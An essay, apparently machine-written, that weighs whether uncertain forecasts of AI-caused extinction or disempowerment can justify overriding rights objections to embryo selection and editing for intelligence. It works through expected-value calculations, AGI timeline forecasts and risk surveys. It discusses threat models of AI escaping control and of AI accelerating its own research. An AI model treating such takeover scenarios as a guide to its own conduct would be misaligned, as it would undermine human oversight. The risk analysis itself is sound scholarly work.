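# Can Uncertain Forecasts of AI Catastrophe Override Rights-Based Objections to Reproductive Enhancement?

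## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Reproductive enhancement means choosing or changing a future child's genes to raise a trait, here mainly intelligence, above the level the child would otherwise be likely to have. Parents who want it usually want it for the child's sake. A small group of writers on artificial intelligence has given a different reason. They fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outperform people across all important intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. They also doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve this problem. Mother Jones (2026) profiled one of them, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years working on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing human embryos.

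Put as an argument about ethics, the reasoning runs:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe: human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
2. More intelligent people could prevent it.
3. Reproductive enhancement would produce more intelligent people.
4. So objections to reproductive enhancement that rest on rights must yield.

Someone could accept every factual claim in this list and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on a moral claim, roughly that a chance of averting catastrophe justifies acts that would otherwise wrong somebody. Benson-Tilsen may not need that claim. In *FAQ*, an essay on whether AGI will arrive too soon for his plan to matter, he writes that reprogenetics (technologies that affect which genes a future child receives) can be done in a "widely acceptable and beneficial way". If he is right, there are few rights-based objections to override. The moral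 claim matters to anyone who thinks that some people would have a valid complaint and wants to go ahead anyway.

Benson-Tilsen treats intelligence as the missing ingredient because he thinks doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where and how to cut. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), he applies this reasoning to AI and adds that researchers get only one attempt at AGI, since a fatal failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He also uses the "reversal test", which is meant to expose status quo bias. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that today's level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help. He concedes that this is no proof. The first step is open to doubt, because less intelligent people might take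 much longer to build AGI. Most of the essay is his answer to the worry that additional clever people would work on AGI themselves. He replies that sufficiently clever people would see the danger sooner and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss.

### Selecting and editing

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm outside the body, usually producing several embryos. A laboratory takes cells from each embryo, sequences the DNA and calculates polygenic scores, which are estimates based on the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the American company Herasight already predicts IQ this way, and screening can cost up to $50,000 on top of IVF, though the American College of Medical Genetics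 and Genomics considers the scores unreliable. The gain is limited because parents can choose only among the combinations their own genes have produced. A 2019 calculation in *Cell*, cited by Mother Jones, put the average benefit of screening five embryos at 2.5 IQ points. Nucleus Genomics, which sells such scores, says the science has advanced a good deal since. Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, with some loopholes, according to Live Science (2026).

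Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo. As the embryo grows, its cells copy the change, and some of them become eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and China sentenced him to three years in prison. The tools have improved since then. In 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University used base editing, which replaces single genetic letters, on one-cell human embryos. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes edits at two sites, one of them in a gene that regulates cholesterol. Egli told The New York Times (2026) that many questions about harmful side effects remained open. Editing for a complex trait such as intelligence would mean altering dozens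 to thousands of stretches of DNA, most of them poorly understood. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction, but the startup Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for disease-causing genes (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

Philosophers usually reserve the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what health requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), so either technique can be treatment in one use and enhancement in another. A company that perfects embryo editing to prevent inherited disease has therefore also developed part of what a programme for raising intelligence would need, even if its founders don't intend to.

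### Whose rights, and against whom

A right belongs to somebody and binds somebody else, and the objections to reproductive enhancement differ on both counts.

The future child's claim is first against the parents. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called it a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off lives the child might later want to lead. High intelligence seems to open futures, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) reports that Nicholas Agar asks whether an IQ of about 160 is obviously better for a child than a moderate one that might bring more social opportunities. Jürgen Habermas worries about parents' authority, since a child can argue with their lessons but not with a genome. The bioethicist James Tabery put it more bluntly to NPR, imagining parents who tell a struggling pupil "We paid for you to be smart". Defenders answer that piano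 lessons and ambitious schools come with expectations too. Embryo selection also raises the non-identity problem. The child would not have existed if the parents had chosen another embryo, so it is hard to say that the choice wronged that child.

Parents may claim a liberty against the state to use reprogenetics, as part of a general freedom to decide about having children, and they may equally claim a liberty to refuse it. Rights can therefore support objections to banning enhancement as well as to compelling it. Even people who favour this liberty disagree about how far it extends. Two Deaf women sought a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. Jonathan Glover thought that they did nothing wrong in conceiving their son, since his life was clearly worth living, but Dena Davis considers it impermissible to set out to have a child with such limited options.

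Women who undergo IVF have a claim to control over their own bodies, against the state and, less formally, against partners or relatives who pressure them. The treatment is physically grueling and carries risks, and NPR found that some people go through it solely to have embryos to screen. Even philosophers who think parents ought to avoid passing on serious diseases mostly do not endorse a duty to use IVF, because they think it would ask too much, particularly of women. Clinics also owe these patients an honest account of how little a score may predict.

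Other people fear that enhancement would devalue them or leave them behind. Disability theorists have argued that screening out embryos with a disability sends a message to people living with it, which Susan Wendell phrased as "We do not want any more like you". Critics of this expressivist argument reply that one can value a person without valuing the disability. People fear being left behind because wealthy families would buy the advantage first. Optimists expect prices to fall, but IVF has existed for decades and is still expensive. In both complaints it is hard to say who owes the duty, because the harm comes from thousands of separate choices, and no single couple devalues anyone very much or creates a genetic upper class. The complaints apply better to a government that regulates or pays for those choices.

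### Constraints and thresholds

Whether any of these claims can rule out a useful act depends on how much force a right has. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Suppose that a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. If the killing has no other effects, a consequentialist has to accept it. Most people recoil, and deontologists explain this reaction by appeal to constraints, which are moral rules against doing something to a person even when doing it would produce better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that a constraint of this kind binds even when breaking it would prevent other people from committing more wrongs of the same sort. On this view, although AI developers whose system killed everyone would wrong everyone, it would not follow that a government may wrong a few people to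 stop them. Critics find such constraints paradoxical, because anyone who thinks these wrongs are bad seems to have reason to want fewer of them.

Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold whatever is at stake. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Few people today defend absolute rights, and those who do choose rights against the most serious wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights cites Alan Gewirth, who held that everyone has an absolute right not to be the victim of a homicidal project. The entry notes that even this right is not absolute if one may kill one person to save a billion. A right to an open future is much less likely to be absolute.

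The more common position is threshold deontology, on which constraints hold until the harm to be prevented passes some high level. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of act "but only up to a certain threshold". On this view one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand if the threshold lies between those numbers. Some versions set the same threshold for every constraint, while others set a higher one for graver wrongs. If the threshold varies in this way, forcing a woman through IVF would take a far greater disaster to justify than letting a willing couple choose an embryo.

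Nobody has a good account of where the threshold lies. If it is a thousand lives, it is hard to say why it is not nine hundred or two thousand. Larry Alexander has pointed out that when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may even be permissible to endanger one more person so that killing an innocent becomes allowed and everyone else can be saved. These puzzles matter less when the disaster is human extinction, which would pass any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed. How to treat a disaster that is only possible remains unsettled, and deontologists have only recently begun to work on uncertain outcomes.

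Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating it, which is acting against it without sufficient justification. In an example like hers, a starving man eats a pie that someone left to cool on a window sill. He may eat it, but he still infringes the owner's right, and he should apologize and pay for the pie if he can. Philosophers called specificationists deny that there was any conflict, because they think the owner's right always contained an exception for starving people. They then have to explain why the man owes anything afterwards. If Thomson is right, an official who overrode someone's rights to prevent an AI catastrophe might be justified but would still owe that person something. For example, a child burdened by an edit that went wrong could claim care or compensation, and so could a woman injured by treatment she did not want.

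### Permitting, funding and requiring

A government can permit reproductive enhancement, pay for it or require it, and each choice affects different people. People on both sides often argue about "enhancement" as though it were one policy.

Permitting enhancement imposes the least on people who want no part in it. It satisfies the claim of parents who want to enhance their children, and the remaining objections are those made on behalf of the future child and by people who fear being devalued or outcompeted. If those objections fail on their own terms, permitting enhancement can be justified without appealing to a possible AI catastrophe.

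Public funding narrows the gap between rich and poor, but it also means the state endorses a view of which children are preferable. Mother Jones notes that Israel pays for families to have up to two children through IVF with genetic testing, mainly to prevent the birth of children with Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease. Paying for higher predicted IQ would be harder to defend because it would not be based on a diagnosis. Robert Sparrow argues that incentives and targeted health campaigns already amount to a form of state control over reproduction, even when nobody is strictly forced.

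Requiring enhancement overrides both the liberty to refuse it and the woman's control of her own body. Hardly any contemporary defender of enhancement goes that far. Julian Savulescu argues that parents are morally obliged to select the child with the best chance of the best life, but he also says that the state should not coerce them. An argument for a moral duty to enhance does not establish a legal duty. Similarly, the AI argument's conclusion that objections "must yield" does not specify which policy they must yield to.

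### Baseline risk and risk reduction

The argument also conflates baseline risk with risk reduction. Baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody takes the measure under discussion. Risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the measure lowers that probability. If the baseline risk is 10% and a programme of reproductive enhancement would lower it to 9.9%, the risk reduction is 0.1 percentage points.

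If 1,000 of 10,000 possible histories would end in catastrophe without the programme and 990 would with it, the programme is unnecessary in 9,000 histories, fails in 990 and prevents catastrophe in ten. Anyone who infringes a right for its sake therefore does so for a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by a tenth of a percentage point still averts eight million expected deaths, which is why the argument remains persuasive even when its defenders concede that success is improbable.

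A high baseline risk does not imply that enhancement would bring a large reduction. A 50% risk that smarter children could do nothing about would give no reason to enhance anyone, whereas a 1% risk that they could halve would give a fairly strong one. Enhancement could even increase the risk if the extra talent sped up the building of AGI. Surveys of researchers on how likely AI is to destroy humanity can at best provide a baseline.

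Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the risk from AI is much larger than his estimate of how much work on reproductive enhancement would reduce it. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%. In *New cause area*, which argues for funding this work, he guesses that having a way out in 40 years rather than 50 would lower existential risk by "a percentage point or something". Both numbers are rough, and they cover different periods.

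The baseline also depends on the policy being considered. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that permitting enhancement would lower the danger from 10% to 9.9%, and requiring it would lower the danger to 9.88%. A government considering compulsion would then start from a baseline of 9.9% and have to justify forcing people by the further reduction of 0.02 percentage points.

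## The plan to raise smarter children in time: how many steps must succeed

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI safety lacks ideas more than it lacks money or staff. Nobody knows how to make AGI reliably do what people want (the alignment problem) or how to persuade the whole world to go without AGI for a century. He lists both, alongside curing cancer, as problems that remain unsolved because no one has had the right ideas. On this view, more funding would not produce those ideas, but smarter people might. *FAQ* compares trying to solve alignment within 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in that time.

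Benson-Tilsen cares less about raising average intelligence than about having many more people at the very top. When he proposed the idea to charitable donors in *New cause area*, a commenter said that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. He called that fantastic if true, but replied that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally clever people, and that the gains from removing lead can be had only once. In the discussion under *FAQ*, he describes his target as letting willing parents safely have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, roughly one in a million. Choosing among a handful of embryos falls far short of that. He proposes that laboratories make eggs or sperm from stem cells and then select or edit the DNA over several rounds, and he lists making the eggs or sperm among the technology's unknowns.

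*FAQ* answers readers who asked why not make adults cleverer instead, since adults can consent and would be ready for work much sooner. It agrees that this would be better if it were possible, and its author says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he sees no method that is likely to work. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from people already living, while anyone experimenting on adult brains would have to wait months or years for each result. The plan's reason for relying on people who cannot consent is therefore technical, and a breakthrough in adult enhancement would remove it.

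Under the reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opponents of enhancement must explain why today's level of intelligence happens to be the best one. His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), provides an explanation. Society restrains dangerous research through laws, stigma and persuasion, all of which have adapted to people as they are now. Intelligence could jump too suddenly for these restraints to keep up, whereas a slow rise might give institutions time to adjust. On this account, moving quickly away from the present level in either direction has drawbacks, even though there is nothing ideal about that level. This reply means that the reversal test alone cannot settle the matter, though it does not prove that enhancement is dangerous.

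### A rescue ten years sooner

Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that a budget of $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology in five to ten years. The children would then need about two decades to grow up, and few parents would use the technology at first. A commenter estimated the wait at around 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before attempting larger changes.

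He answers with a calculation. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Suppose that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and that extra work on reprogenetics would bring this forward to year 40. The extra work then helps only if AGI would have come in between, so it reduces the risk by

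(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

With *h* at 5%, humanity has a 12.9% chance of reaching year 40 and a 7.7% chance of reaching year 50, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen calculates the results for 5% and 10%. The other two rows use the same formula.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance that AGI arrives within 15 years | Risk reduction from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
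| 2% | 26% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 54% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 79% | 1.0 point |
| 25% | 99% | 0.001 points |

The benefit peaks at 8.2 percentage points when the yearly chance of AGI is about 2.2%. Little danger falls in the decade between the two dates if AGI is less likely than that, and if it is much more likely, it will almost certainly have arrived before year 40. Benson-Tilsen regards anyone who gives AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years as overconfident. A yearly chance of 10% implies just under 80% over that period. At 25% a year, having the plan succeed a decade sooner would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world.

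In these figures, Benson-Tilsen assumes that AGI kills everyone unless somebody has solved alignment first, and that the rescue, once it comes, is complete and permanent. If AGI without solved alignment would be fatal only half the time, every number in the last column would fall by half. Surveys of AI researchers, which the next section covers, give much lower odds of catastrophe than he assumes.

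The formula leaves out the possibility that someone else solves the problem first. If another group has a 3% chance each year of solving it for good, and *h* is 5%, the value of having the enhanced cohort ten years sooner drops from 5.2 points to about 1.4, because in many scenarios the problem is already solved by the time the cohort grows up.

Assuming a constant yearly chance may make the plan look worse than it is. If someone thinks rates of 5% and 25% are equally likely, the correct method is to calculate the benefit at each rate and average the results, which gives 2.6 points. Using the average rate of 15% gives only 0.12 points. Nearly all of the 2.6 points comes from the possibility that AGI is slow to arrive. This is the best mathematical support for Benson-Tilsen's claim that people who expect AGI soon should still care about reprogenetics, as long as they are not sure.

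A halt to AI development would help the plan too. If governments stopped all progress towards AGI for 20 years and the yearly chance then went back to 5%, a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 would be worth 14.4 points. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen writes that if enhanced people could solve alignment in time but present-day people could not, producing enhanced people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. He considers a halt a top priority and wants to use the extra time for reprogenetics.

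### Four more things that have to go right

The formula gives the value of a rescue that does arrive. To estimate what a decision to pursue reprogenetics is worth, one has to multiply by the chance that the decision leads to such a rescue. At least four things have to happen, and the probabilities here are illustrations rather than findings:

- the technology delivers large gains in intelligence to many children (0.5);
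- the extra effort really does save ten years (0.5);
- the grown cohort finds a solution (0.3);
- companies and governments adopt it in time (0.5).

Each number assumes that every step above it has succeeded. Their product is 0.0375, so with *h* at 5%, the risk reduction falls from 5.2 percentage points to about 0.19, or roughly 1 in 500. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still mean about 15 million fewer expected deaths.

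An optimist might put the chance of a solution at 0.6 and each of the other three factors at 0.8, which gives 1.6 percentage points, or 1 in 63. A pessimist who chose 0.1 for the solution and 0.2 for each of the others would get 1 in 24,000. The date of AGI can matter even more than these judgments. With the original four factors, a 10% yearly chance of AGI gives about 1 in 2,800, and a 25% yearly chance gives about 1 in 2.8 million.

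The chance that the cohort finds a solution is the hardest of the four to estimate, because no such cohort has existed. The closest evidence is discouraging. Several million people alive today probably have an IQ above 145, and a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that almost none of them work on the danger from AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but expected to continue to see enhancement as highly valuable. He added that influencing other traits, through good parenting or genetics, would be important in that case.

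The 1 in 500 figure is for an effort with an even chance of saving ten years. A law or subsidy with an even chance of saving only one year would reduce the risk by about 1 in 6,600. Anyone justifying a particular policy by its effect on AI risk therefore has to say how many years it would save, and nobody appears to have tried.

In the comments on *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says it is mostly reasonable for society to ignore AI when it judges reprogenetics, partly because a child wanted for the sake of humanity's survival is to some extent being used. In the comments on *New cause area*, he asks for a "motivational firewall" so that a supposed benefit to humanity does not become an excuse for pressuring parents. His estimate is meant to guide people choosing what to work on, not governments. He borrows the card players' maxim that someone in a losing position should play for the few cards that could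 still win, however unlikely they are. He adds that the third person to join a neglected field can achieve more than the 3,000th person to join AI safety. These are sensible reasons for a scientist or a donor to take a long shot, but they don't bear on whether a state may override somebody's rights to take one.

### Do long chains understate the odds?

Some people distrust this kind of estimate on principle, because splitting an event into enough stages and giving each a modest probability always produces a tiny number. That number may reflect the splitting more than the event. Two common errors are to overlook other routes to the same result and to ignore that success at one stage may make success at the next more likely. Both are possible here, and it is easy to check how much they could change the estimate.

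*FAQ* lists other ways enhanced people might help if alignment proves too hard even for them. They might find out how to keep a ban on AGI in force, develop better enhancement for the next generation, or solve enough of the world's material problems that people lose interest in gambling on AGI. Suppose these routes together have a 0.2 chance of working, independent of the 0.3 chance of solving alignment. The chance that alignment or one of these routes succeeds is then 0.44, which improves the overall chance from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 350. Including the possibility that the effort saves three years when it fails to save ten brings the figure to about 1 in 280.

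Correlation between the steps makes a bigger difference. Half of all possible histories might be favourable, with a 0.5 chance of a solution and a 0.8 chance of everything else, and the other half unfavourable, with chances of 0.1 and 0.2. The average for each step would be the same as before, but the overall chance would be more than three times as high, at 1 in 150. Such correlation is plausible, because a world that funds reprogenetics generously and regulates it competently might also be better at listening to the people it produces.

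But some correlations lower the plan's chance of success. AI that speeds up stem-cell biology is probably also closer to AGI, so the scenarios in which the technology arrives early may be the ones with the least time left. The list also omits some steps. Regulators have to allow the technology, parents have to want it, and enough of the children have to grow up wanting to work on this problem. *FAQ* adds that solving the problem may take wisdom, persistence or sanity. If nobody can find the genes for those traits, enhanced children will have them only by chance. One extra step with a probability of 0.5 would more than cancel the gains from the alternative routes and the three-year saving.

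The objection is fair, then, and could justify multiplying the estimate by three or four, but not by a hundred, because the estimate can never exceed the formula's result. Even if all four steps were certain to succeed, the plan would reduce the risk by 5.2 points with *h* at 5%, and by 0.001 points with *h* at 25%.

### How enhancement could make things worse

The plan assumes that smarter people would reduce the danger. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen makes the strongest case he can that they would increase it. He does not believe every argument as stated, but says some "give me some real pause".

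The main worry is that enhanced people would speed up AGI research more than efforts to make AGI safe. In this argument, "Red" research scales up existing methods in large data centres, while "Blue" research looks for new ideas. Blue research benefits most directly from extra brainpower and is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Red research offers money and prestige, so its leaders would compete hard for enhanced recruits. They might also hurry if they expected cleverer people to replace or stop them.

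Alignment research may be less able to use the same talent. Capabilities researchers can try many things at once, see which work, and combine the results. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on the AGI systems they worry about, and much of their progress comes from learning why an approach fails. Benson-Tilsen suspects that they also depend more on patience, humility and other traits that IQ tests measure poorly. He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from extremely clever people, while capabilities research benefits from people somewhat cleverer than average. If that is right, a programme that raised intelligence only modestly could do more harm than one that failed completely.

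Regulators would probably gain least from higher intelligence, because persuading legislators takes time and legwork more than new ideas. Disputes over enhancement could also distract governments from AI or set them against one another. Parents willing to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to break other rules, and might raise their children to do the same. He compares increasing intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

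tsvibt has a general answer to such worries. If society steers its cleverest people into building something that could kill everyone, that is itself a terrible problem, and solving it will take brainpower. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but it does not show that the enhanced would fix society before society put them to work on AGI.

A chance that the plan backfires could make its expected benefit negative, because the harm has to be subtracted, whereas another uncertain step would only make the benefit smaller. In the illustrative numbers, there is a 25% chance that the technology works and arrives ten years early, and if it does, a 15% chance that the cohort prevents the catastrophe. Suppose the cohort might instead do an equal amount of harm. If the chance of that is 5%, the overall risk reduction falls from 0.19 percentage points to 0.13. At 15% there is no benefit left, and at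 20% the programme raises the risk by 0.06 points.

Enhanced people could do harm on that scale by speeding up AI. Suppose that ordinary researchers would have solved alignment in year 50 without their help. If enhanced people doubled the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 10% between years 30 and 50, they would reduce humanity's chance of surviving until year 50 by 5.1 percentage points, almost exactly as much as an early rescue would have raised it. Anyone who claims that the plan has even a small benefit must therefore believe that a rescue is more likely than a disaster of this kind. Benson-Tilsen believes this, but says in *New cause area* that he is not sure.

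### When AGI might arrive

Because the yearly chance of AGI affects the result so strongly, the plan depends heavily on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen used to forecast a late arrival. In *Views on when AGI comes* (2023), he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and put the median around 2075. He thought important ideas about intelligence were still missing, and he still doubts that anyone has found them. In *FAQ*, he argues that language models largely copy skills that people have already written down, and that AI will not speed up the most important research much because coding never limited it. He made a similar case earlier in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Abram Demski.

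Expert forecasts from the spring of 2026 fit Benson-Tilsen's plan quite well. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave a median of 2047. Years 40 to 50 of Benson-Tilsen's calculation run from about 2066 to 2076. If the probability the experts left for the years after 2065 is spread evenly up to 2100, about 5.7 percentage points fall in that decade, slightly more than in his example with *h* at 5%. The match is loose, though,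 because a system that does office work well might not be the kind that would take over the world.

The panel may also have underestimated the speed of progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Progress on software tasks is a better guide to AI's usefulness in AI research than to its performance across all occupations.

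METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence for an early date. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a doubling of the pace counts against Benson-Tilsen's expectation that AI would do little for the research that matters.

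Experts disagree about what happens next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then run away, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of such a runaway in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of a runaway above 50%.

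Erdil's median corresponds to a yearly chance of 4.8%, which brings the plan back to about 1 in 500. Kokotajlo's view is harder to convert to a yearly chance. An even chance of AGI within three years works out to about 21% a year, and if that rate continued, the plan would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of making the difference. But he need not think the rate would stay that high if three years passed without AGI. If it fell to 5% a year from then on, the plan's chance would be about 1 in 900. On either reading, someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears has less reason than Erdil to expect enhanced children to prevent the catastrophe, because on Kokotajlo's view there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before any child conceived today is old enough for school.

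## Surveys of AI catastrophe risk: what they found and how much they can justify

Few people who have answered surveys about AI catastrophe are as pessimistic as Benson-Tilsen's calculation assumes. Median estimates run from about 0.4% to 25%. They vary partly because people disagree and partly because the questions differ, with "catastrophe" meaning anything from a million deaths to human extinction.

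### What the surveys asked

The last section gave the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's dates for AGI. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, its organizers asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a disaster that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That threshold is over 800 million deaths, far more than in any war but short of extinction. A future in which machines took control without killing anyone would not count.

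The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI by that year can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the medians for disaster by 2050, which were 1% and 5% for the same two scenarios. Each figure is conditional on its scenario, so an overall probability would also depend on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate about 6% for 2100.

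People who work on these dangers give higher figures. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so some of that 25% may reflect the risk of nuclear war or other causes. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought that a future without human control might still be good. All of them had already decided that the problem deserved their attention, and one critic of the results guessed that the circle invited to the summit accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

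AI researchers in general are less alarmed, though the best-known figures for them are now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading venues. About half of them, 1,321, estimated the probability that advances in AI would one day cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median does not represent a consensus. In answer to another question, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

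The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The expert figure is imprecise because so few AI experts took part, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%.

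The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their estimate for extinction. The tournament's 3% and the 10% that experts gave in 2026 are estimates for different disasters, so the difference between them doesn't show that alarm tripled.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
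| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or equally severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
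| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Surveys produce much higher estimates when they count less severe outcomes as catastrophes. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about outcomes that included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the highest result, a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause harm on that scale within five years. That is more than fifty times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but it includes far less severe outcomes.

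People can also give a sizeable probability of catastrophe when asked, even if they rarely think about it. When another team asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Yet *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. They might want that for many reasons besides extinction, so their support cannot be converted into a probability of extinction.

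### How easily the numbers move

The tournament's organizers also surveyed college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, their median estimate was a 5% chance that humanity would die out by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

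The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is impossible to tell which had more effect. Either way, these respondents probably had no settled estimate before they were asked. An employee of the institute that ran the tournament expected a weaker effect on superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities, and on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a tiny fraction of it would matter. If the format changed AI researchers' answers by a factor of only ten, their 5% could as easily have been 0.5%.

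The wording of the question does affect AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. A narrower disaster cannot be likelier than the broader one that includes it, yet the median estimate rose from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only slightly higher on the narrow question (51%) than on the broad one (47%), but because people answer in round numbers, that was enough to double the median. Respondents to the same survey also gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

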